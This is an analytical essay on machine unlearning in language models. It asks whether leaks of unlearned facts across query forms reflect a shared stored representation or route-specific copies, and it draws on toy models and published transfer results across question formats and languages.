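# Shared fact representations versus route-specific copies: two explanations of why unlearned knowledge leaks

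## The leak and its two explanations

Machine unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Developers of large language models want this because privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand the deletion of their data, models can reproduce copyrighted novels, and some knowledge of biology could help someone build a weapon. The clean solution would be to train a new model without the unwanted text, but that costs too much to repeat for every request, so developers usually adjust the existing model with brief extra training.

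Unlearned knowledge often leaks. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer questions about the novelist Stephen King with "I don't know". The model declines to say when King was born, but picks the right year when offered a choice between 1947 and 2004. In the paper's measurements, refusal training on a Llama 3 model more than halved the probability of correct answers to plain questions but barely changed multiple-choice results. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that forgetting was largely confined to the exact questions used in training.

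The model may leak King's birth year because it stores the year once and the training blocked only the path that leads there from a plain question. Or it may hold separate copies of it for different ways of asking, and the training changed one of them.

A *fact* is a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Stephen King, born in, 1947). A *query form* is a way of asking for a fact: an open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice item, a true-or-false statement, a question in another language, or one step of a longer question. The *forget set* is the set of examples used for unlearning training, and it often contains only one query form. A *retrieval route* is the chain of internal computation that leads from one query form to the answer. *Unlearning leakage* occurs when a supposedly unlearned fact returns under queries that were not in the forget set.

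Unlearning is usually considered successful if the model behaves like one retrained without the forget set, as in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). This definition fits facts a little awkwardly, because a model retrained without one biography of King would still learn 1947 from other pages. For a fact, it makes sense to set a stricter target, that no form of query should produce the answer more often than guessing would.

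### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer, the standard design for language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

So each position has a running total of what the earlier layers contributed, and every layer works on that total. Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward component processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

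Much of the discussion about "where facts are stored" goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). A feed-forward layer computes FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, leaving out some constants. The layer compares the incoming vector x with each row of K, called a key. The strength of the match sets the weight on the corresponding row of V, called a value, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. To see what the keys detect, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text openings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. One key in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

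If a layer is pictured as a table, the same experiments suggest that a fact is spread across many entries rather than held in one. A typical input activated hundreds of entries per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry. If a model stores a fact "once", it must do so in a combination of many parameters.

The best-known outline of the whole process comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continues with "Apple", and described three steps:

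1. Early feed-forward layers build up information about the subject at the last token of its name. Cancelling those updates in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the subject-related words that the researchers could otherwise decode from that position.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position.
3. Attention at the final position extracts the wanted attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

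This kind of extraction occurred in roughly 70% of predictions, so it is common but not universal. The feed-forward layers also aren't the only place where associations are stored. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, some attention head encoded the pairing of subject and answer in its own parameters. Even a single route can therefore depend on associations stored at two different depths.

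All of these queries were also simple sentences to complete. On a multiple-choice item, the model instead has to output the letter "A" and never produces "1947". The two explanations disagree about whether the model uses the same stored association to reach that letter.

### What unlearning training acts on

Most of the unlearning results in this debate come from three training objectives.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, which lowers the loss −Σ log p(xₜ | x₍earlier₎) to make each token of a text more probable given the tokens before it. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) raised that loss on the sequences they wanted the model to forget. But the loss has no upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient ascent keeps pushing it up at full strength after the text has become improbable, until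 the model produces gibberish.

Their fix, **negative preference optimization**, minimizes (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) for each forget example, where p is the current probability of the text, p₀ its probability before unlearning, and β a constant. Its gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight that shrinks towards zero as p falls, so examples the model has already unlearned have almost no further effect on it.

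**Refusal training** fine-tunes the model on questions paired with answers such as "I don't know". A related method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the original answer.

These objectives all score strings of text, and none contains a term for the fact itself. A developer can lower the probability of one string, or raise the probability of a refusal after one kind of question, but whether the change carries over to other ways of asking depends on how the model stores the fact.

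### One store or several

The *shared-representation account* holds that all routes use one stored representation of the fact. That representation may span many neurons and several layers, as long as the same parameters serve every query form. Changing those parameters should then affect every route. If a model refuses the open question about King but still picks 1947 from a list, then on this account the training must have left the representation largely intact and altered something between it and the refusal. This is called *suppression*, because the model stops expressing a fact whose parameters are still in place.

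On the *separate-copies account*, different routes rely on different stored copies. Training on open questions changed only the copy that open questions use and left the multiple-choice copy intact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) state this view most clearly in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. A well-designed database has a "single source of truth", so every query about France's capital uses the same record. They isolated partly distinct parameters for the same fact under different tasks, and argue from this that language models lack such a source.

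They also distinguish this claim from plain redundancy, in which a model keeps several interchangeable copies of a fact, any of which could serve any query. Redundancy would make a fact hard to delete, but it wouldn't explain why the fact disappears under one query form and survives under another. The copies would have to be tied to particular query forms to explain that.

The King example fits either account, since a blocked path and an untouched second copy would produce the same outputs. It also fits a mixed case, in which routes share an early representation of the subject and diverge later. The mixed case has some direct support. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they found candidates almost entirely in the first six layers. The same neuron responded to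 Barack Obama under most variant spellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris stayed the same across languages. For 131 of 200 entities, reversing the sign of the entity's neuron selectively damaged recall about that entity. The effects were weaker in the other six models, so they may be partly specific to Qwen.

Work on multilingual recall shows what a later split could look like. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) inserted the vector from the final position of an English prompt into the model's run on a prompt in another language. The model still extracted an answer from the subject in the new prompt, but gave it in English. They conclude that subject enrichment is independent of language, while answer extraction depends on it.

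*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) places the split even later. The correct answer rose in the model's rankings in English and the target language together, around layer 12 of LLaMA 2 and layer 15 of BLOOM, and the two diverged only in later layers. If so, the languages share even the answer for some layers, and only its wording is language-specific. The two findings don't quite agree, and language is only one kind of query form, so neither shows where an open question and a multiple-choice item would separate.

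### Where the two ideas came from

The idea that a model holds its facts in one store, which different prompts can reach, comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly. The largest version of BERT, a leading model of the time, captured relational knowledge about as well as a database that conventional software had extracted from text. Changing the template could raise or lower the score, so they concluded that it was a lower bound on the model's knowledge. That conclusion already favours a shared store, because it assumes that the knowledge exists apart from the wording and that a poor template merely fails to reach it.

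A year later Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, tested the supposition. A model that had memorized "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might have learned only the sentence (rote memorization), a link between Obama and Hawaii regardless of the relation (generic association), or the fact in a form it could use with other wordings. They trained the model RoBERTa on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O", so that a link between a person and a place would not be enough. After the model had memorized 98% of the statements, they changed the wording.

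| Query wording | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original statement | 98% |
| With an added ellipsis | 95% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| As a question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Least successful wordings | 3% to 13% |

The model had learned more than this apparent rote memorization suggests. When the researchers trained it briefly on examples in the new wording, accuracy reached 90% after at most 500 of them. Those examples cannot have taught the model the birthplaces of the other 99,500 people. Those facts must already have been in the parameters in some usable form, and the extra training supplied a way to reach them. This worked much less well in a copy of the model without pretraining, where accuracy on some wordings stayed at 1% to 4% even after 500 examples, so the flexibility seems to come from general exposure to language.

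Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, reach a similar result by changing a model's internal state. Their small model could complete "The capital of X is" for invented countries but not "- Capital of X:". They replaced a single vector in the failing run, the one just before the answer, with its counterpart from the successful wording, and accuracy rose from 0 to 96%. A vector from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well, so the improvement can't have come from the vector containing the answer.

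Both experiments favour a shared store, with access that depends on the form of the query. They show that failure on one form need not mean that a copy is missing. But they tested facts that researchers had recently trained into the model, using queries that all required it to produce the name itself. A model trained on King's birth year thousands of times, in biographies, quizzes and lists, could still store more than one copy.

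### What turns on the answer

If all routes read one representation, a single well-placed change could be enough to remove a fact from all of them. Ye and colleagues propose a method that roughly assumes this. They edit one feed-forward matrix so that the model's internal representation of "Stephen King" turns into that of "Donald Trump", whatever the query form. If each route has its own copy, a forget set has to cover every route, and there is no obvious limit to the possible query forms. Auditing also gets harder, because a clean result on open questions would be weak evidence of a clean result on multiple choice.

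In the mixed case, a change to the shared early representation should affect every query form, but the model uses that representation for everything it knows about King, including his novels and his birth year. A developer who wants to delete only a person's home address probably has to intervene later, where the routes may already have separated.

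## Working out what each explanation predicts

Writing the two explanations as small equations lets us calculate what each predicts when training changes one part of a model. We predict the *log-odds* of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives it. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 4 to about 98%, and −4 to about 2%.

### Two toy models

On the shared-representation account:

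log-odds on route r = g_r × v

Here v is the strength of the single stored representation, and g_r is the *access strength* of route r, meaning how well that route can retrieve the representation. If g_r is zero, the route never produces the fact, however large v is.

On the separate-copies account, every route has a store of its own:

log-odds on route r = g_r × v_r

Real query forms also differ in how often a model that knows nothing answers correctly. With four options, it picks the right letter a quarter of the time. A constant for each route would account for this, but it cancels out when we compare log-odds before and after unlearning, so the examples below set it to zero, which is the correct value for a choice between two answers.

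A second experiment by Jang and colleagues supports treating access as separate from the fact. They taught two models the same invented capitals from the same plain statements. They had earlier trained one model on five query forms about other countries, and the other only on statements. They then tested both models on the new capitals in a list format that neither had been trained on. The model trained on varied queries got 97.7% right and the other got none. Earlier training on queries about currencies helped almost as much as training on queries about capitals. So a model can learn how to answer a kind of query before it learns the facts, and many facts can share the same g_r.

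### One step of unlearning

Suppose the forget set contains only route A, and nobody trains route B. Both routes have access strength 2, and v = 2, so both start with log-odds of 4.

Unlearning lowers A's log-odds, g_A × v, by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the log-odds. A small change in v changes the log-odds by g_A = 2 times that amount, and a small change in g_A changes them by v = 2 times that amount. A step of size 0.5 therefore subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 from each parameter, leaving both at 1, so A's log-odds fall from 4 to 1. B's access strength is still 2, but B uses the same weakened store, so its log-odds fall from 4 to 2 × 1 = 2.

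The *transfer ratio* summarizes how much of the forgetting carried over:

transfer ratio = drop in log-odds on the untrained query form / drop on the trained one

A dropped by 3 and B by 2, a ratio of 2/3. The ratio is below 1 even though A and B share a single store, because part of A's drop came from its own access strength, which B doesn't use.

The ratio also depends on how far training goes. If training has shrunk g_A and v to a fraction x of their starting values, A is 4x² and B is 4x, so the ratio is 1/(1 + x). It starts at 1/2 for very small changes and approaches 1 as A approaches zero. A measurement taken early in unlearning would therefore make the store look less shared than it is. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a similar order of events when a model's parameters were moved in a straight line from their original to their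 unlearned values. Word-for-word reproduction of the forgotten text fell first, and the ability to answer questions about it fell later. This fits the toy model, though a second copy that training reached late would produce much the same pattern.

B's own access strength matters too. If g_B were 0.5, B would start at 1 and fall to 0.5, a transfer ratio of 1/6. If g_B were 4, B would fall from 8 to 4, and the ratio would be 4/3. The store is the same in all these cases. What stays constant is the fraction that B loses, which is always half. So a single store doesn't predict any particular transfer ratio, but it does predict that several untrained query forms will lose the same fraction of their log-odds, as long as training leaves their access alone. (The starting points do matter for this comparison, so a researcher would have to estimate them.)

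### Why probabilities mislead

In probabilities, the same step takes A from 0.98 to 0.73 and B from 0.98 to 0.88, so B's drop divided by A's is 0.4 instead of 2/3. Near 0 and 1, even a large change in the model's raw score for a token can have little effect on its probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of moving a prediction from 99% to 99.9999%, which requires a rise of 9.22 in the raw score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a raw score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

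This affects how to read published results on leakage. In Ye and colleagues' work, for example, refusal training cut probabilities by 58% on plain questions and 5% on multiple choice. If both had started at 80%, the transfer ratio would be about 0.11, which would look like near-total leakage. If plain questions had started at 50% and multiple choice at 98%, the same percentage cuts would give a ratio of about 0.97, which would look like almost complete transfer.

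For multiple-choice items, *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a practical substitute for log-odds. The researchers subtracted the log-probability of the most probable wrong letter from that of the right one. They told the model to output exactly one option letter so that refusals wouldn't lower the score. Scoring the letter and scoring the text of the option can give different results. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), brief retraining restored the original accuracy when the researchers scored letters, but not when they scored the answer text.

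### Why leakage can't decide the matter

Now suppose training can change only g_A, not the store. A step of 0.5 lowers g_A to 1 and A to 2. A step of 0.75 lowers g_A to 0.5 and A to 1. B stays at 4 throughout.

With separate copies, a step of 0.5 lowers both g_A and v_A to 1. A falls to 1 and B, which has its own copy, stays at 4.

| What training changed | A | B | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
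| Nothing yet | 4 | 4 | |
| One store: the store and A's access | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| One store: only A's access | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Separate copies: A's copy and A's access | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so the answers alone can't show whether the model has a blocked route or has lost one of two copies.

Adding more query forms to the test does little to distinguish the two explanations. Refusal training on questions about Stephen King could easily produce a block that affects only open questions about King. If access can vary by fact as well as by route, both a single store and separate copies can produce any pattern of log-odds.

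*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a simple version of the same problem. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only one node predicts every output correctly, as does one that mentions both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question either, because the two nodes are interchangeable. To find out how many nodes there are, a researcher has to intervene on them. If the researcher forces one node to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that leaves out that node predicts 0.

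Unequal access also complicates a statistical argument for separate copies. Elhelo and colleagues reasoned that if facts are independent of the task, the log-probability of a correct answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. The data clearly did not fit this sum. In the final version of a 7-billion-parameter model, the interaction between fact and task explained 23% of the variance. But the toy model with one store also produces an interaction, even though it stores each fact once, because it multiplies the fact's strength by the route's access strength. Suppose two facts have strengths 1 and 3, and two routes have access strengths 1 and 2. The log-odds are 1 and 3 on the first route and 2 and 6 on the second, so the gap between the facts is 2 on the first route and 4 on the second. I would read the result more narrowly, as evidence against a store that all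 query forms reach equally well.

 

### How separate copies can look shared

It is just as easy to mistake separate copies for a shared store. Suppose each route activates its own pattern of neurons, k_A or k_B, and the log-odds on a route depend on how well one set of weights matches that pattern. Even if the model learned the two associations separately, the copies partly occupy the same weights if the patterns overlap. A gradient step against A then also lowers the log-odds on B, and for patterns of equal strength, the transfer ratio equals their cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 2/3 gives a ratio of 2/3, the same as the single store in the worked example.

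*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives the standard formula for how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. For small training steps, the effect depends on how much the two prompts' gradients overlap, meaning how far they push the same parameters in the same direction. The transfer ratio measures that overlap, and a shared fact representation is only one possible cause of it.

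So partial transfer is weaker evidence of shared storage than it may seem. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, argued that any forgetting in languages outside the forget set implies that the languages store facts in shared regions. But overlapping copies or general damage to the model would also cause some forgetting in those languages.

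Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how general damage can arise. They built a small memory network that maps each subject's key to an answer. The keys all share one component. They then trained the network on new facts whose answers all came from one half of the vocabulary. Each update pushed the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to the strength of the shared component. Recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed. Yet even at the lowest point, the network still ranked the correct answer to most of those facts first among the answers in that half, and recall partly recovered as training on the new facts continued. Testing a fact on two routes during the collapse could have shown both failing together, whether or not the routes shared a store.

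The remedy is to measure accuracy on facts that unlearning should have left alone. For example, in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts about 250 well-known people, places and works from models that accept both text and images. After gradient ascent on text alone, accuracy on the targeted facts fell from 85.1% to 55.1% on text questions, and from 82.6% to 74.2% when a picture replaced the subject's name. The second drop looks like modest transfer, but accuracy on picture questions about other subjects, which the models should still have answered, fell about twice as much, from 80.8% to 63.8%.

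When training updated all the parameters, the other three methods reduced accuracy on picture questions about targeted and untargeted facts by amounts within about one percentage point of each other. With a lighter kind of training, three of the four methods reduced accuracy on targeted facts by one to three points more than on the others. General damage could therefore explain most of the apparent transfer from text to pictures. It is a less likely explanation for the results in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), where forgetting of targeted facts spread across languages, while untargeted facts changed little outside the language used for unlearning.

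Control facts are also the only way to recognize the mixed case by its behaviour. If routes share a representation of the subject but have separate copies of the fact, then:

log-odds on route r = s × v_r

where s is the strength of the subject representation. With s and both copies at 2, the usual step takes A to 1 and B to 2, and the transfer ratio is 2/3 again. The equation is the shared-store equation with different letters. The difference lies in what else depends on the common factor: v serves only King's birth year, while s serves everything the model knows about King. A useful test therefore includes:

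- **Other facts about the same subject.** If King's novels disappear along with his birth year, training has probably damaged the subject representation.
- **Unrelated facts in the trained query form.** If these fall, training has lowered access for the whole form.
- **Unrelated facts in the untrained query form.** If these fall as well, the damage is general, and only the drop beyond theirs can count as transfer.

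### Predictions for six tests

| Test | One shared store | Separate copies | Mixed case | What the result counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of forgetting | All forms weaken if the store changes, none if only access does | Untrained forms stay intact unless copies overlap | Untrained forms weaken if the shared part changes | No transfer: nothing. Transfer beyond control facts: weak support for a common part |
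| Overlap of located parameters | A common core plus separate access parts | Little overlap specific to the fact | Overlap in early layers, little later | Weak either way |
| Ablation of a common component | The fact disappears from every form, and other facts survive | No component has this effect | The subject's other facts disappear too | Loss on every form, with controls intact: strong support for a common part. No loss: weak support for copies |
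| Order of learning during training | The fact appears at about the same time on every form the model has mastered | It appears at different times | The model recognizes the subject early, and the fact appears form by form | Same time: nothing. Different times: weak support for copies |
| Retraining one route | Other weakened routes recover too, unless each has its own block | Only the retrained route recovers, unless copies overlap | Others recover in part | Recovery beyond control facts: weak support for a common part. No recovery: nothing |
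| Storage cost | Each extra form costs little per fact | Cost grows with the number of forms | Cost grows more slowly | Weak either way |

**Overlap** is weak evidence because a search for the relevant parts can return different parts for the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The study extracted 75 circuits, the sets of connections that seemed to do the copying. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one group also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. A low overlap between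 the parts found for open questions and for multiple choice could likewise come from the search, even if both formats use the same computation.

Ablating a common component can give strong evidence of a shared representation, but only under some conditions. The researcher has to find the component using one query form and then test it on the others, since a search over all the forms at once could collect every copy. The component also has to carry the fact itself. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) switched off 12 neurons in a small model and reduced its preference for the correct capital by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they took on questions about other countries, the answers barely changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal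 that the model needed for all the questions, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Replacing a component's activity with its activity for another subject is therefore a better test than switching it off.

A failed ablation is less informative because other components may take over, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes. Yavuz found something similar in two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the villain Scar. Changing 12 neurons often made the model give the intermediate answer. Among the riddles where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to produce that answer in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

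Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report an intervention that fits the mixed case, at least for languages. When they removed the part of the weights that several languages shared for a set of invented facts, the model forgot the facts across languages. Removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language. This is better evidence than their earlier inference from partial transfer, although facts learned in fine-tuning may be stored differently from facts learned in pretraining.

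**The order of learning** is hard to interpret because routes can have unequal access to the same store. Suppose a model counts as knowing a fact once its log-odds reach 2, and v grows steadily during training. A route with access strength 2 reaches that threshold when v = 1, but a route with access strength 1 reaches it only when v = 2. The fact then appears at different times even though there is only one store. Elhelo and colleagues, who use the order of learning as a test, also point out that a fact can appear on two tasks together for reasons unrelated to shared storage.

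**Retraining** steps in the opposite direction from unlearning. In the worked example, unlearning left A at 1 and B at 2. A retraining step of 0.5 on A raises v and g_A to 1.5, so A recovers to 2.25 and B rises to 3 without being trained. However, overlapping copies would produce a similar rise, and if unlearning had blocked each route separately, retraining A would reopen only A. A route could also seem to recover because of how the retraining sentences were built. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on text that resembled the forget set in sentence structure almost fully restored the forgotten information after about 24 steps, while text that resembled the test questions restored much less.

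**Storage** matters because a model has limited capacity, and copies use it up. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model that saw only biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, this fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100%. A model that used entirely separate vocabularies for the two formats, which prevented any sharing between them, still completed 51.5% of the biography facts. The ordinary model did worse than this one, which was forced to keep two copies, so interference between the formats must have added to the loss. We therefore can't infer the number of copies from the size of the loss.

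## Measuring whether forgetting carries over to other query forms

The transfer test is the easiest of the six to run because it needs only a model's outputs. A single transfer ratio can easily be misleading, but a full matrix of ratios, with controls, avoids most of the problems.

### Filling the matrix

1. Choose several query forms, and a set of facts that the original model answers correctly in all of them. Record the log-odds of each fact on each form.
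2. Choose control facts, some about the same subjects and some about unrelated ones, and record those too.
3. Unlearn the target facts on one form. Stop once their log-odds on that form have fallen by a set amount, such as 3, because the transfer ratio changes as training continues.
4. Measure the target and control facts on every form.
5. Return to the original model and repeat with each of the other forms as the training form. Repeat again with different target facts, to see how much the results vary.

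Each row of the matrix belongs to a training form and each column to a test form. The entry for training form i and test form j is the transfer ratio with the general damage taken out:

transfer from i to j = (target drop on j − control drop on j) / (target drop on i − control drop on i)

The controls in this formula are the unrelated facts. If the denominator is close to zero, the model has not selectively forgotten the target facts, and that row can't be used.

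The query forms also have to ask for the same fact. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on several variations of questions such as "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" and found that forgetting consistently failed to generalize. Rewording the question or using another name for Charles leaves the fact unchanged. "Who is the father of Prince William?" reverses the relation, and a model might store the reverse separately even if all questions in the original direction used one representation. "When is Prince Charles's son's birthday?" requires a second fact. These last two questions are useful in an audit, but they are poor evidence about how the model stores the original fact.

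It also helps to keep the results for each fact separate, because two query forms that each retain half of the facts could retain the same half or opposite halves, and their averages would be the same. Hwang, Kim and colleagues similarly argue in *Knowledge Beyond Language* that scoring one language at a time does not capture how information is spread across languages.

### Questions, blanks and multiple choice

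Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to measure what they call form-dependent bias, the tendency of unlearning to work only on the query form used in training. It covers 200 well-known people and four query forms. The first three are plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and multiple-choice items that ask for the same facts as the blanks. The fourth repeats the plain questions but tells the model to spell the answer character by character, so Stephen King's pseudonym becomes "B_a_c_h_m_a_n".

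They unlearned these people from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Refusal training used questions and answers, while gradient ascent used running text such as short biographies. The table gives the drop in the average probability of the correct answer. The figures in brackets are the drops for facts that the model should have kept.

| Query form | Llama 3, refusal training | Llama 3, gradient ascent | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, gradient ascent |
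|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 58% (48%) | 42% (8%) | 33% (13%) | 43% (16%) |
| Blanks | 34% (29%) | 49% (21%) | 24% (35%) | 41% (16%) |
| Multiple choice | 6% (5%) | 20% (8%) | 11% (12%) | 3% (1%) |
| Spelled-out answers | 19% (14%) | 15% (4%) | −3% (−7%) | 55% (42%) |

Refusal training on Llama 3 lowered scores for the controls nearly as much as for the targeted people. Without the controls, the results would look like classic leakage, which Ye and colleagues call *cross-task transfer failure*. Converting the averages to log-odds gives drops of 1.27 for the targets and 1.18 for the controls on questions, and 1.19 and 1.14 on blanks. The conversion is rough, since the log-odds of an average aren't the average log-odds. A drop of only about 0.1 in log-odds was specific to the targeted people, so a transfer ratio based on it would be mostly noise.

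The model seems to have learned mainly to refuse questions. Ye and colleagues noticed that it sometimes refused questions unrelated to the targets. Its performance also fell on TriviaQA, which uses open questions, but hardly changed on two multiple-choice tests. The training blocked a route to facts in general, so the result is weak evidence about where the model stores King's birth year.

Gradient ascent caused forgetting that was clearly specific to the targets. After subtracting the controls, the log-odds on Llama 3 fell by 0.79 on blanks and by 0.42 on multiple-choice items about the same facts, so about half of the effect carried over. On Mistral the two figures were 0.69 and 0.07, or about a tenth. (Neither form was the training form here, so these ratios compare two untrained forms.)

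Ye and colleagues propose an explanation for this gap that involves no second copy. Training on a biography of King lowers the probability of the token "1947" but not of the letter "A", because the biography doesn't use "A" as an answer. They call this *unseen token generalization failure*. If training mostly affected the last step, where the model turns its one stored birth year into the token "1947", the model could still read that year, match it to an option and output the letter. But a separate multiple-choice copy that training left untouched would also explain why the model answers "A".

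The spelled-out answers help somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. They respond to the same open questions as the ordinary answers, so the model presumably looks up the fact in much the same way and only the output tokens differ. On Llama 3, the drop on spelled-out answers, net of controls, was 28% of the drop on ordinary answers, so changing the tokens was enough to hide most of the forgetting. On Mistral, spelled-out answers showed about half of the ordinary drop and multiple choice only a tenth, so unfamiliar output tokens are probably not the whole explanation. A useful test would be to have the model answer multiple-choice items by writing out the option's text. If the forgetting appeared in the text but not in the letter, that would point to the tokens.

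How a query is divided into tokens also matters. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.6% of alternative divisions brought back the answer a model had given before a localized edit or unlearning step. Language models are normally trained only on the standard division, so they have had no occasion to store a separate copy of a fact for each unusual one. More likely, the change was too specific to one exact input. A low entry in the matrix can likewise result from a narrow change to a single store.

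### Scientific claims

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tests whether forgetting transfers in both directions. The researchers wrote questions about each claim in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, blanks, and assertion–reason items, which pair a statement with a proposed reason for it. They split the questions into two sets, unlearned on one and tested on the other, and then swapped the sets.

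The unlearning experiment on medical claims in the model OLMo used gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on facts to keep. Most of the forgetting was limited to the set used for unlearning. Unlearning on set 1 lowered accuracy from 79% to 36% on that set, but only from 66% to 61% on set 2. Unlearning on set 2 lowered accuracy from 66% to 32% on that set, and from 79% to 69% on set 1.

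The results for Llama 3 gave the opposite impression under a version of negative preference optimization that also trains on facts to keep. Unlearning on set 1 lowered accuracy from 72% to 27% on set 1 and from 56% to 15% on set 2. This looks like complete transfer, but the same model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%. The paper's control questions could hardly reveal such damage, because the training rewarded correct answers to questions of that kind. Accuracy on them rose from 63% to 70% for cited papers and from 83% to 94% for other information in the same papers. Control facts for a transfer matrix should be ones that were not used in training.

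### Languages

For languages, researchers have tested full matrices of pairs, unlearning facts in one language and querying them in another. Most of this work uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can choose the language in which a model learns about them, and that choice greatly affects how to interpret the results.

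Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught the model Aya-Expanse 8B about all the authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of them in one language at a time. After unlearning in English with negative preference optimization, the probability of correct answers about those two authors fell to 26% of its previous value in English, 71% in French, 74% in Korean and 98% in Hindi. For the authors the model was meant to retain, it stayed at about 98% or more in every language. General damage to the model therefore can't explain the modest transfer to French and Korean.

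Forgetting spread further with gradient difference, which reduced the French figure to 25% but also did more damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. The pattern across pairs of languages was similar under all three training objectives, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between their matrices, so it seems to come mostly from the model and the languages. Forgetting transferred more between languages with similar syntax, though syntactic distance accounted for only 12% to 16% of the variation.

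The model had seen every fact in ten languages, so it could have formed a separate copy for each. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, by contrast, taught Qwen2.5-7B about the authors in a single language, then made it unlearn two of them in the same language or another. The researchers scored answers out of 100 by whether they matched the correct answer in meaning. The table shows the change in score for questions in the teaching language.

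| Taught in | Score before | Unlearned in the same language | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −29 | | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −11 | −3 | | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | |

(The scores in other languages started at only 4 to 16, so they had little room to fall.)

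The Turkish row is the strongest evidence that the languages share some representation of the facts. A model taught in Turkish could barely answer questions in English, scoring only 11, yet unlearning on those English questions lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44. Unlearning a separate English copy of the facts couldn't have caused that drop. General damage doesn't explain it either, because scores for the authors the model was supposed to remember changed very little.

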